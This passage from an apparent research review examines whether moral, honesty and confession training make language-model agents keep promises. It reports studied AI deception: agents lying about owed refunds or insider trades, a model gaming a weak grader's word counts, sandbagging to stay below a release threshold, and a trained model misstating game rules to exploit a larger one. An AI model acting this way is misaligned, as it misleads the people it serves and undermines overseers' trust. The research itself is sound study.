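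The apparent transfer of the duty rule is hard to interpret because copying the partner's last word, combined with a preference for the lower number, would produce most of the same choices. The researchers also could not compare moral training with asking the original model to be moral, because without fine-tuning it rarely gave a permitted answer.

An and Du (2025), in *MoralReason*, also argue that the test games resemble the training game too closely to prove generalization. They trained a model with four billion parameters on 119 written dilemmas, such as whether to kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. The model earned 3 points for a choice that fitted a given moral theory, lost 1 for a choice that didn't, and got a small bonus for using the theory's vocabulary. On 50 unseen dilemmas, an alignment score, on a scale of 0 to 1, rose from 0.21 to 0.96 for utilitarian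 ethics and from 0.21 to 0.66 for duty-based ethics. Training on virtue ethics didn't improve the score. An and Du reported the best score from any point in training, measured on those same 50 dilemmas, so the gains are probably somewhat inflated.

Moral training may be more robust in larger models. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) trained models with similar rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma, then gave them short stories with a moral choice, along with hostile instructions about what role to play. After moral training, a 27-billion-parameter model resisted these instructions much better, but it still gave way when told to be one ruthless fictional character. It also became less accurate on a standard ethics test.

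### Teaching from worked answers

A designer can also skip the trial and error and show a model the right answers. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o. One version was meant to be self-interested. The other was meant to follow an economist's reading of Kant, asking what would happen if everyone acted as it did. Its utility is

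*U* = (1 − κ) · *A* + κ · *B*

where *A* is the payoff it expects given what it believes others do, and *B* is the payoff it would get if its partner used the same strategy. The weight κ was 0 for the self-interested version and 0.5 for the Kantian one.

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this Kantian agent cooperates even with a partner that is certain to defect. Cooperating is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and defecting is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. Lu and colleagues used a version in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before choosing. An agent can then cooperate when it moves first and copy the other player's move when it moves second. If everyone did this, everyone would cooperate, so the agent can protect itself without violating its principle.

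Each version learned from only 400 examples. Each example contained the game with its own payoffs, a worked calculation, and the strategy with the highest utility. Lu and colleagues made sure that in four-fifths of the examples, other types of agent, such as altruists, would have chosen a different strategy. The table compares the results with those of people who played the game with the same six sets of payoffs.

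| | Cooperates when moving first | Returns cooperation | Cooperates after a defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| Original GPT-4o | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| Self-interested version | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Kantian version | 98% | 89% | 6% |

The Kantian version behaved much like the original, which already returned cooperation and punished defection. The training mainly made it more sensitive to payoffs. In one set of payoffs, mutual cooperation gave each player 45, while betraying a cooperator gave the betrayer 90 and the cooperator 10. If everyone cooperated when moving first and betrayed when moving second, players who took both roles equally often would average 50, more than the 45 from mutual cooperation. Here the Kantian version returned cooperation only 32 percent of the time. This follows from the theory, but it also means that such an agent will betray a cooperative partner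 if the average payoff would be higher when everyone did so.

Neither version applied its principle consistently to new games. In a trust game, the self-interested version returned money 55 percent of the time, although keeping it always earned more. In an ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other can refuse, it turned down every offer of 15 points even though refusing left it with 10. The Kantian version always proposed an equal split and accepted 49 percent of unequal offers, whereas the theory predicts that a Kantian player will propose an unequal split and accept any offer.

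Lu and colleagues also tried tasks further from the training data. They asked each version to rate from 0 to 100 how willing it would be to buy a self-driving car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more people. The self-interested version's rating was 20 if a family member was in the car and 87.5 if a co-worker was. The Kantian version's ratings were 66 and 67, and the original GPT-4o's were 66 and 71.

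In a market with two sellers, prompts that stressed long-run profit led every version to charge more than the competitive price of 1.47. The Kantian sellers charged the least and the original GPT-4o the most. When the prompts stressed competition, the Kantian sellers often went slightly below 1.47. Each pairing had only three runs per prompt, but the differences suggest that training on a few hundred examples about one game can shift behaviour in quite different settings.

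Describing the same preferences in the prompt, without training, worked less well. GPT-4o stayed highly cooperative whether the prompt described it as selfish or moral. OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini hardly cooperated in these games without special training, so how much moral training a model needs depends heavily on the model.

### Will an AI keep its word only while it pays?

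Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that the effects of any such training would last in an AI far more capable than people. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence would abandon a deal with humans once it had nothing more to gain from it.

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a reputation for reliability benefits people only in the long run, and natural selection could not easily produce people who keep their word exactly when their reputation is at stake. It instead produced a general distaste for cheating, which sometimes makes people keep promises that leave them worse off. Yudkowsky and Soares think that training neural networks is unlikely to produce the same distaste. An AI without it could still keep promises for practical reasons, but those reasons disappear once nobody can punish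 it.

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect that even if training an AI on examples of kept deals created a lasting preference, it would be only as close to deal-keeping as a taste for ice cream is to an interest in reproduction. Evolution favoured a liking for sugar and fat because calories helped people's ancestors survive, and people now satisfy that liking with a food their ancestors never had. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially after training to talk like honourable people, but they expect this to break down as an AI becomes superintelligent. They compare its early promises to those an adult made at age four.

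People also could not tell a sincere AI from an insincere one. Yudkowsky and Soares point to programs that can read each other's code. One of these, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its partner will cooperate with it, and two FairBots do cooperate. A partner that wants FairBot's cooperation therefore has a reason to be trustworthy. Humans cannot examine an AI's future decisions this way, so the AI has no such reason to keep its word to them. Frank's account of conscience among people also requires that others be able to recognise it.

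### What transfer tests can show

The experiments show that training can make a model cooperate when defection would score higher. The versions of Gemma trained with moral rewards cooperated when they were prompted to get the highest score and their partner chose at random, so they could not have been protecting a reputation. But Yudkowsky and Soares already allow that training can do this in weaker AIs.

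A model might cooperate because it aims to treat its partner well, because it habitually chooses a certain word, or because it does whatever its trainers seem to reward. All three earn full reward in training. Swapping the words helps to detect the habit, as it did for Gemma. Ordinary tests are not enough to detect a model that cares only about reward, as the patient deviator in Diplomacy showed. That would require situations in which the model believes that nobody is scoring it and can see that betrayal would benefit it. None of these studies included such a situation.

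The welfare models' failure in Defective Coordination looks like a small example of what Yudkowsky and Soares predict. The designers rewarded the total payoff, and the models learned something that matched it only in the training game. However, the two-billion-parameter Gemma model is very weak by current standards and may have been unable to reason about the payoff table. A stronger model might grasp the intended principle, but it would also be better at noticing when following it is not to its advantage. No transfer test on today's models can show what would happen after a large increase in ability and power.

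The main reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that training can shape motives directly. Evolution could favour honour only through its effect on reproduction, but a designer can reward promise-keeping itself, even when the promise is secret and keeping it goes against the agent's interest and helps no one's reputation. The duty reward works this way. It doesn't include the game's payoff, so the model gains nothing by cooperating just to earn points. A designer can also test for the wrong motive, change the training data and start again. On this view, training doesn't have to arrive at the human shortcut by chance, because the designer aims for the disposition that the shortcut produces.

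This makes a direct motive possible but doesn't guarantee it. The reward still acts only on behaviour, so it cannot favour the intended motive over another that produces the same choices in training. More varied training would rule out more of the alternatives. For example, including games like Defective Coordination would have penalised unconditional cooperation, and shuffling the labels would have penalised a preference for one word. The disagreement is largely about whether the remaining motives would be close enough to the intended one, and whether they would stay close as the AI became more capable.

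*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* agrees that AIs may end up with strange, inhuman drives, but treats this as less worrying than Yudkowsky and Soares do. *Honorable AI* outlines a plan that relies on an AI keeping its promises even in extreme situations, and suggests that such an AI may be easier to make or find than such a person. The plan also seems to require a way to tell whether the AI is lying when it agrees to the deal.

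## Honesty training for language models

Honesty training aims to reduce false statements, including promises that an agent makes without intending to keep them. Developers have rewarded models for leaving listeners with accurate beliefs, fine-tuned them on examples of honest answers, and rewarded them for confessing afterwards. Most tests concern facts, such as whether a house has a garage. A few experiments also recorded what the model did, which makes them more informative about commitment-keeping.

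### Rewarding accurate beliefs in the listener

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, measured deception by its effect on the listener. One language model plays a speaker with private information, and another plays a trusting listener. The information is a short list of facts, each true or false. A seller who wants a buyer to view a house, for example, knows whether it is big, whether it has a garage, a basement and a backyard, and whether the neighbourhood is quiet. A language model then estimates what the listener believes about each fact. The score, called belief misalignment, is

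*M* = (*D*ₙ − *D*₀) / *n*

where *D*₀ is the number of facts the listener had wrong at the start and *D*ₙ is the number they have wrong after the speaker's *n* messages. Suppose a buyer starts out wrong about two facts. A seller who corrects both in two messages scores −1, and a seller who leaves the buyer wrong about three scores 0.5.

This measure can detect deception that involves no false statement. In one conversation, a charity worker promoted a planned kitchen and avoided mentioning how little the charity had done so far. A judge model that checked each message for deception found none, but the donor ended up believing that the charity had already helped 100 children. The measure can also classify an honest speaker as deceptive. If a seller truthfully tells a buyer that a house has many bathrooms, the buyer may wrongly infer that it has many bedrooms.

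Besides the house sale, the tasks were advising a patient on how to have more energy, asking for a donation, and dividing a set of items. No prompt in the default setting asked for deception, but the judge classed about 26 percent of speakers' turns as deceptive. Twenty people rated 60 of the dialogues. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.67 for the share of deceptive messages and 0.74 for the best of the older measures.

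Abdulhai and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B as the house seller. The table shows the main results, with both scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Meta's assistant version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuned on filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Reinforcement learning against misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Abdulhai and colleagues report a 77.6 percent reduction in deception, from 0.49 to 0.11. The seller's task reward also fell by about a quarter. Some loss is expected because an honest seller will lose buyers who would not want the house. Fine-tuning on filtered dialogues halved misalignment without lowering the reward.

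The training clearly made the seller more informative, but its effect on lying is harder to judge from the 77.6 percent figure, which is not the percentage drop in the number of lies. Before rescaling, scores in the house task mostly ran from −1 to 0.5. If the rescaling is linear over that range, a seller who left buyers' beliefs unchanged would score 0.67. Even Meta's assistant would then have left buyers slightly better informed on average, and the trained seller would have left them much better informed. The test conversations also came from the same house task as the training, so they don't show whether a model trained to be honest as a seller would also be honest as a fundraiser.

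### Extending the reward to promises

Belief misalignment concerns facts that are already settled when the speaker talks, so it would not penalise a sincere promise that the speaker later broke. A designer could extend it to promises by waiting to see whether the speaker keeps them.

Suppose that in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the partner first thinks the agent is 50 percent likely to cooperate, and a promise to cooperate raises this to 90 percent. If the agent keeps its promise, the partner's error falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so *M*, the change in error, is −0.4. If the agent defects, the error rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so *M* is 0.4. With a penalty of *w* times *M*, betraying a cooperator gains the agent 2 points but loses it 0.8*w*, so it keeps its promise if *w* is above 2.5.

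But an agent that announces defection, lowering the partner's estimate that it will cooperate to 10 percent, and then defects also shrinks the error from 0.5 to 0.1. It earns the same honesty bonus as an agent that promised to cooperate and did. As with the consistency penalty, selfish agents in this game would learn to announce defection truthfully. The extended reward also resembles guilt aversion, because if the partner ignored a promise, the error would stay at 0.5 whatever the agent did, and the reward would give the agent no incentive to keep the promise.

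### Agents caught between a company and its customers

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests agents whose employer would gain from a lie. In one case, a company owes a customer a refund to their card, but the agent's private instructions, which don't mention lying, favour keeping the money in the business. The benchmark, KnownLieBench, has 112 cases about refunds, security deposits, insurance claims and similar matters, including 48 in which the company is right to refuse.

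Before each conversation, the same model answers a neutral question about what the company owes. The deception rate includes only cases where it answers correctly, so ignorance cannot explain a false denial. The check doesn't cover other false claims, such as an invented fee. When customers began with medium trust, GPT-5.5 never lied, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in 52 percent of cases.

The researchers then tried to train Llama-3.1-8B to stop lying, which it did in about half of the cases set aside for testing. Some training rewarded the agent when the customer received what the company owed, and other training did so when a judge model found no lie. The table shows the change in the deception rate, in percentage points.

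| Reward | Training method | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer gets what is due | Imitating the best conversations | −11 | −18 to −3 |
| Customer gets what is due | Comparing better and worse conversations | −5 | −14 to +2 |
| Customer gets what is due | Reinforcement learning | −2 | −10 to +6 |
| No lie found | Imitating the best conversations | −2 | −11 to +6 |
| No lie found | Comparing better and worse conversations | −1 | −10 to +7 |

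Only the 11-point fall, from 51 to 40 percent, is statistically clear. The study also included five comparisons with training that favoured the company, making ten in total. If the ten were independent and none had a real effect, there would be about a 40 percent chance that at least one interval excluded zero, so this result needs repeating. The researchers also used small add-on adapters and did not tune the training settings, so stronger training might have a larger effect.

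The reward behind the one clear result depended on whether the customer got the refund, not on whether the agent lied. An agent that has decided to give the refund has no reason to invent a policy. In one matched case, the original model made up a store-credit rule to avoid refunding a customer's card, while the trained model issued the refund. When the rule is a retailer's own published policy, the company has in effect made a promise, and the agent must choose whether to honour it. The result is therefore more relevant to commitment-keeping than most honesty tests are, although the agent did not make the promise itself.

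Training on the judge's verdicts had the side effect of making the agent's lies succeed more often in conversations where it had no incentive to lie. The share that succeeded rose from 41 percent to 76 or 77 percent, whether the training favoured honesty or the company. The intervals are wide, but a developer who only counted lies would miss such a change.

### Training on general honesty data

Another approach is to fine-tune a model on examples of honesty unrelated to the situation where it will later have an incentive to deceive. In some examples, a prompt encourages the model to deceive the user, and the model answers honestly or discloses the instruction. In others, the model has already deceived the user and admits it when questioned. Training uses only the honest replies, so the model does not learn to imitate the earlier deception.

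In November 2025, Anthropic published tests of fine-tuning and other honesty methods on models built to lie. According to a short summary, *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, fine-tuning on general honesty data raised honesty from 27 to 65 percent across five test settings. The training data did not cover the topics the models lied about, so the increase is evidence of transfer, although about a third of the answers were still dishonest.

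Models built to lie are an imperfect test of honesty training, because teaching a model to say something false may also teach it to believe it. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving) reports that existing models of this kind often can't be shown to believe the opposite of what they say. If such a model sincerely believes its answer, correcting the answer doesn't make the model more honest.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, used models that already give false answers instead of training models to lie. Chinese developers train their models to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. Qwen3 models often refuse or state falsehoods when asked about these topics, but they sometimes answer correctly, so they evidently have the information. They can also identify their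 own false answers almost as well as an uncensored model can.

In one study, researchers tested Qwen3-32B and a smaller model on 90 questions on which Qwen3-32B had done especially badly, and compared the answers with more than 1,500 checked facts. Fine-tuning on honesty data about unrelated topics was among the methods that most reliably increased truthful answers, but no method eliminated false ones.

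Two of the other successful methods needed no training. One was to put 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions in the prompt, and the other was to have the model continue a plain text instead of replying as a chat assistant. If a few examples or a change of format can get a model to answer truthfully, honesty training may work partly by breaking the model's habit of evasion, without giving it a new motive to be honest. Methods that don't require access to a model's weights also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B, but Casademunt and colleagues did not fine-tune the larger models.

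There is also some doubt about whether the honest content of the training data is what matters. In *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, mid-sized models trained on their own plausible but false reasoning usually behaved almost the same on other tests as models trained on true reasoning. Even training on statements that contradicted what a model knew had only a weak effect on unrelated kinds of dishonesty. If a model has no general disposition to deceive, honesty training may have no single disposition to correct. A fair test of honesty data would therefore include a comparison model trained on similar text that does not teach honesty.

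### From honest answers to conduct

*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same type of honesty data but measured actions as well as statements. Its agents manage a simulated investment portfolio. They receive a public recommendation to hold and a private tip that a merger is imminent. An agent can trade on the tip, which is illegal, and must then report the basis for its decision to a manager, who asks a direct follow-up question. In some runs one agent does everything, and in others three agents divide the work of gathering information, planning and deciding.

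The honesty data contained nothing about insider trading. The table shows results for seven open models, as shares of all runs.

| | Traded on the tip | Lied in the report | Kept lying when questioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, before training | 35% | 32% | 31% |
| One agent, after training | 24% | 19% | 16% |
| Team, before training | 68% | 62% | 62% |
| Team, after training | 37% | 32% | 30% |

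Honesty training roughly halved the share of team runs that ended in a lie, mainly by reducing the number of illegal trades. Among teams that made such trades, about 91 percent lied in their report before training and about 86 percent did afterwards. For single agents, the same share fell from about 91 to 79 percent.

This is the best evidence in this group of studies that honesty training can carry over to behavior, but the cause of the effect is uncertain. Learning to disclose harmful instructions may have made the models more alert to wrongdoing in general, or fine-tuning may have made them more inclined to follow the public advice to hold. A comparison with models trained on neutral text would help separate these explanations.

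Onyame and colleagues got larger reductions with a further stage of training that they call PACT. It has three steps.

1. A small model learns from the honesty data and then stays fixed as the teacher.
2. A student, usually a larger model that has also learned from honesty data, writes its own answers to further prompts.
3. At each token, or fragment of text, training compares the probabilities that the two models give to every possible next token, and moves the student closer to the teacher.

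The difference that training reduces is

Σ *s*(*v*) · ln[*s*(*v*) / *t*(*v*)]

where *s*(*v*) and *t*(*v*) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token *v*. If the student gives a probability of 0.5 to a token that would begin a lie, and the teacher gives it 0.01, that token adds 0.5 × ln 50, or about 1.96, to the sum. A token to which both give 0.5 adds nothing. Because the student writes the text, it gets corrections on answers it would really give, including bad ones.

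After PACT, single agents kept lying when questioned in 6 percent of runs, and teams did so in 15 percent. When the firm's existence was threatened, teams kept lying in 28 percent of runs, down from 87 percent before any training. Scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by at most 3.2 percentage points. In one set-up with a high risk of detection, however, teams of the smallest Llama model traded illegally in 20 percent of runs after PACT, compared with 15 percent after ordinary honesty training.

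Two of the five pressure conditions varied the strength of an earlier refusal, the closest this study comes to a commitment. Persistent lying also fell in those conditions, but that measures whether agents concealed a trade, not how firmly they stuck to a refusal. The experiment also doesn't show how an honesty-trained agent would fare in a team with agents without that training.

### Making a model represent others as it represents itself

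Self-other overlap training changes a model's internal activity directly. Researchers give the model pairs of prompts that are alike except that one refers to the model and the other to someone else. They then adjust the model so that the two prompts produce more similar activations, the numbers its network computes as it reads. This should make deception harder, on the theory that deceiving someone requires keeping their point of view separate from one's own.

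Carauleanu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, tested self-other overlap training with a scenario in which a would-be burglar asks the model where to find a valuable object. After training, the share of deceptive answers fell from 73.6 to 17.2 percent for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, from 100 to 9.3 percent for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, and from 100 to 2.7 percent for a 78-billion-parameter model.

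The scenario also shows how others could exploit an honest agent, since the truthful answer helps the burglar. The method does not distinguish a partner who deserves candour from one who will take advantage of it. The method's effect on promises is harder to predict. An agent that treats a partner's interests somewhat like its own might be reluctant to betray them, but it would then resemble the prosocial agents described earlier, which accepted bad deals from selfish partners. An agent also needs to keep track of who made each promise.

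### Rewarding a confession

A developer can also train a model to report honestly on its answers without changing the answers themselves. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes a model that learned from 770 examples to admit its own factual errors. When questioned, it also admitted to hidden objectives that it had been given in its instructions and had pursued in more complex tasks. This goes well beyond the training data, which covered factual errors rather than what the model was trying to do. A partner who could get a truthful answer to "do you intend to keep this agreement?" would be well protected against insincere promises.

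In OpenAI's version of honesty training, the model answers a request and then writes a second output, called a confession. The confession lists the instructions the model should have followed, says whether it followed them, and notes any doubts or conflicts. A judge model rewards the confession only for honesty, and the model keeps the reward for its original answer even if it confesses to cheating. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to an anonymous tip line on which a model can turn itself in without losing what it gained.

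Barak and colleagues expect a model to find it easier to confess honestly than to fool the confession judge. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task succeeds 10 percent of the time, while a trick fools the grader 50 percent of the time. The trick earns more reward on average. Denying the trick in the confession might also fool the judge half the time, but a model that admits it can point to the trick as evidence. If such an admission convinces the judge more than half the time, honesty earns more reward in the confession.

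In one experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge to grade both the model's answers and its confessions. The model had to write sentences with exact numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after a sentence that did not have 12 words, and the judge became worse at spotting failures. During the same training, the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted its failures almost every time.

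Barak and colleagues also compared the model's confessions before and after training, in situations unlike the training tasks. Training made the model more likely to name the instruction it had violated and explain how, but made little difference when the model had behaved well. An apparent exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which the model learned that a score above 50 percent would prevent its release. It often admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay below the threshold. Barak and colleagues describe most of these cases as borderline. The missing motive still matters to a partner deciding whether to trust an agent again, because a deliberate betrayal is a worse sign than a mistake.

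A model's confessions can improve without the model becoming more honest. Barak and colleagues found that a model was more likely to give a false account when it had been confused about the task than when it had misbehaved on purpose. Training could therefore improve confessions by making the model check its work more thoroughly. A clearer test of honesty would need a setting in which the model deliberately lies in its confessions before the training.

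Confessions can also miss problems that the form doesn't ask about, even when the model answers every question honestly. When OpenAI gave a monitoring program the confession in addition to or instead of the model's written reasoning, the monitor did better on some tests and worse on many others. Many of these tests were about what had influenced an answer, which confessions are not designed to reveal.

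### Why an honest confession can leave the betrayal in place

Suppose an agent has promised to cooperate in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game and expects its partner to do the same. A truthful confession earns *c* points. The agent gets 3 + *c* if it keeps its promise and reports this, and 5 + *c* if it defects and admits it. Defecting earns 2 points more however large *c* is, so an agent trained this way could break every promise and truthfully admit it each time. Barak and colleagues say that confessions serve to report misbehaviour, not to prevent it.

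The designer could use the confessions to enforce a consistency penalty, deducting *k* points for each broken promise that comes to light. But this gives the agent a reason to lie. Suppose the judge catches a false denial with probability *q*, in which case the agent loses *k* and earns nothing for the confession. Admitting the betrayal is worth 5 + *c* − *k*, and denying it is worth 5 + (1 − *q*)*c* − *qk* on average. The agent does better by admitting it only if

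*qc* > (1 − *q*)*k*

If *k* is 2.5, which is enough to deter an honest agent from betrayal, and the judge catches half of all denials, *c* must be above 2.5. If the judge catches only one denial in ten, *c* must be above 22.5. OpenAI avoids this conflict by letting the model keep its original reward, but the model then still has an incentive to misbehave.

Confessions could still affect behavior through the people who read them. An operator might withdraw an agent that admits to breaking agreements, or warn its partners, who could then shun it as the Diplomacy agents shunned deviators. But if those consequences fed back into the agent's training, the agent would again have an incentive to hide its betrayals. Training against an outside check raises a related problem. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) reports that training with lie detectors can produce either honesty or evasion.

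### When selection favours winning

Developers who train models for honesty usually also train them for success, and the two goals can conflict. Researchers reported in March 2026 that language-model agents that were evolved to win drifted towards deception, and that honest strategies transferred less well than deceptive ones, possibly because an honest pitch must rely on real strengths, which differ from task to task, while exaggeration can work on any trusting listener.

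The effect of ordinary post-training also seems to depend on whether misleading people helps with the task. Abdulhai and colleagues compared base models with the assistants that Meta built from them. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, belief misalignment rose from 0.20 to 0.67 in the house sale but fell from 0.52 to 0.33 in the nutrition task and from 0.60 to 0.52 in the charity task. A developer who tested only the nutrition task would have concluded that post-training made the model more honest.

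Rewarding success doesn't always make a model lie more, at least in short training runs. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, training Llama towards the outcome the company preferred changed its deception rate by 0 to 8 percentage points, and none of the increases was statistically clear. Only 10 percent of the model's original conversations had ended with that outcome, so it had few successful examples to imitate, and the reinforcement learning lasted 50 steps. Rewarding success for longer could have a stronger effect.

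Training a model to succeed at tasks may undo earlier honesty training. Confession training has an advantage here because the judge does not need to know the correct answer to a task. Barak and colleagues point out that developers can therefore include it in all of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning, so that the reward for honest reporting lasts as long as the pressure to succeed. This would preserve the honesty of the model's reports but would not change the pressure on its conduct.

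### Sincere promises and kept promises

The insider-trading and customer-service experiments bear most directly on commitment-keeping because they measured what agents did when honesty or fair dealing put them at a disadvantage. In both, some training aimed at honesty improved conduct in cases outside the training data. Neither tested whether agents keep promises they have made themselves. The results on house sales, censored topics, models built to lie and the burglar's question concern statements of fact, while those on confessions concern an agent's past behaviour.

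Most of the broken announcements in Shi and colleagues' games were promises that were false when the agent made them, and honesty training could still prevent those. But an honest agent could announce a selfish plan, or make a sincere promise and later change its plan.

Researchers could test whether honesty training also makes agents keep their word by letting an honesty-trained model promise something it intends to do, then raising the reward for breaking the promise before it acts. Comparing it with a model that made the same promise without honesty training would show whether the training affects later conduct or only whether the model is sincere when it promises. The test should also include partners without the training, since an agent that truthfully reveals its next move gives them the same advantage that exact-move contracts in Diplomacy gave to agents that broke them.

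## Cooperative language models against trained opportunists

An honest or generous agent may do well with agents like itself but lose badly to a partner trained only to win. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested this by training some language models to maximize their own payoff and others to cooperate, then having them play one another. They also tried a method that teaches a model to cooperate as long as its partner does.

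### Three games, one of which needs talk

Each game has two players and lasts ten rounds. The simplest is the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt disguises the game by calling the two actions A and B.

In Split No-Comm, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls. Each item is worth 1 or 10 points to a player, depending on its kind, and both players can see all the values. Each player proposes how many items of each kind to keep. If the proposals for one kind add up to more than ten, the game divides those items in proportion to the proposals. Over many rounds, both players do best if each item goes to whoever values it more, but in any single round a player does best by asking for everything.

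In Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. Each receives a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Neither player knows who has the winning hand, so each sends one free-form message before making a proposal. Both hands and both proposals become public after the round, which exposes any lie.

If both players report their hands truthfully and the one with the losing hand asks for nothing, the other gets 100 points. Each wins half the time, so both average 50. If both always ask for all ten coins, each gets five, worth 50 points to one player and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. The player with the losing hand is tempted to ask for all the coins because doing so earns 5 points instead of 0, but it lowers the partner's score by 50. A convincing lie about the hand could earn that player 10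 points and lower the partner's score by 100.

The messages are cheap talk. Because they mostly concern the hands, the game tests honesty and restraint more directly than it tests promise-keeping.

### Training each model on its own payoff

Piche and colleagues first used ordinary reinforcement learning to train small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, each playing against itself. The algorithm compares a player's result in one game with its results in other games that started from the same random seed, and makes the more successful choices more likely.

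Every model became greedy in all three games, losing whatever friendliness it had picked up from earlier training. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models at first earned more than players that always defect, but gradually began defecting themselves. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before adopting it.

The greedy agents in Trust-and-Split asked for all the coins after telling the truth about their hands, so a test that checked only their messages would have rated them honest.

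Piche and colleagues found that trained models lied to partners that would believe them. They trained a Qwen model with seven billion parameters against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, run at low reasoning effort. The small model did poorly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to gain at the larger model's expense, and the gap kept widening. Sometimes it misstated the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that its partner should therefore ask for less. GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim and used its reasoning for arithmetic. GPT-5 nano, also at low effort, accepted similar false claims in a single training run. More reasoning might have protected both models, but Piche and colleagues did not test this.

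Skill at taking advantage of one partner may generalize to others, though the evidence comes from haggling over a price, which is not a social dilemma. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to buy goods from another model. Its reward was the share it captured of the gap between its budget and the seller's cost. With a budget of $50 and a cost of $30, a price of $35 gave a reward of 0.75. The buyer first learned to open with low offers, then made offers so low that talks stalled, and finally learned to persuade. It captured more of the gap than models over ten times its size, and it stayed effective against stronger sellers not used in its training.

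### Rewarding the total

The designer can instead reward each agent with the sum of both players' payoffs, as in the welfare reward that Tennant and colleagues gave to Gemma. In Trust-and-Split, agents trained this way averaged 49.9 points with each other, almost the maximum. When paired with agents trained only on their own payoff, they averaged 17.5 points and their partners averaged 50.6.

Generosity alone should have left the summed-reward agents with 25 points, since a cooperator still gets half the coins whenever it has the winning hand. They evidently asked for too little even in some of the rounds where they had that hand. They had never needed to protect themselves in training, because both players always had the same goal.

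### How Advantage Alignment works

Piche and colleagues wanted agents that cooperate but stop when a partner takes advantage. They adapted a method from Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, who had developed it for small neural networks. An advantage measures how much better things turned out after a choice than they usually do. Ordinary training makes a choice more likely if the agent's own advantage was positive. Advantage Alignment replaces that number with

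credit(*t*) = *A*(*t*) + βγ · *B*(*t*) · *H*(*t*)

*H*(*t*) = Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ · *A*(*k*)

where *A*(*t*) is the agent's own advantage in round *t*, *B*(*t*) is its partner's, and the sum runs over all earlier rounds *k*. The discount γ, a little below 1, gives recent rounds more weight. The designer sets β, the strength of the added term, and a β of 0 gives ordinary training again. (Neither letter has the meaning it had in the models of guilt and promising.)

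*H* is a running record of how well the agent has done. The added term favours choices that benefit the partner when this record is good and choices that hurt the partner when it is bad.

In the third round of a game with β = 1 and γ = 0.9, if the agent's advantages in the first two rounds were 1 and 2, *H* is 0.81 × 1 + 0.9 × 2, or 2.61. If cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 2 for its partner, ordinary training would make cooperation less likely. The added term is 0.9 × 2 × 2.61, or about 4.7, which raises the credit to 3.7 and makes cooperation more likely. The table also shows the credit for defecting, if that has an advantage of 1 for the agent and −2 for its partner, and the credits after two bad rounds with advantages of −1 and −2.

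| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −1 | 1 |
| After two good rounds | 3.7 | −3.7 |
| After two bad rounds | −5.7 | 5.7 |

The result resembles tit-for-tat, and Duque and colleagues found that their agents learned something very close to it in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

They derived the added term from self-interest, without requiring the agent to care about its partner. They assumed that the partner also tries to maximise its own return and chooses an action more often the more it expects to gain from it. If the partner's action in round 2 helped the agent, the agent benefits from encouraging that action, which it can do by treating the partner well in round 3 so that the action pays off. If the partner's action did harm, treating the partner badly in round 3 makes that action less attractive.

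The method's formula gives it two weaknesses. Duque and colleagues proved that the added term vanishes when both agents already play a Nash equilibrium. Constant mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, so the term alone cannot move two agents out of it once they have settled there. Also, if β is too large, an agent can earn credit by doing badly and then hurting its partner, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. Piche and colleagues saw this happen, and used the smallest β that reliably moved training away from greedy play.

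### Cooperators, opportunists and reciprocators

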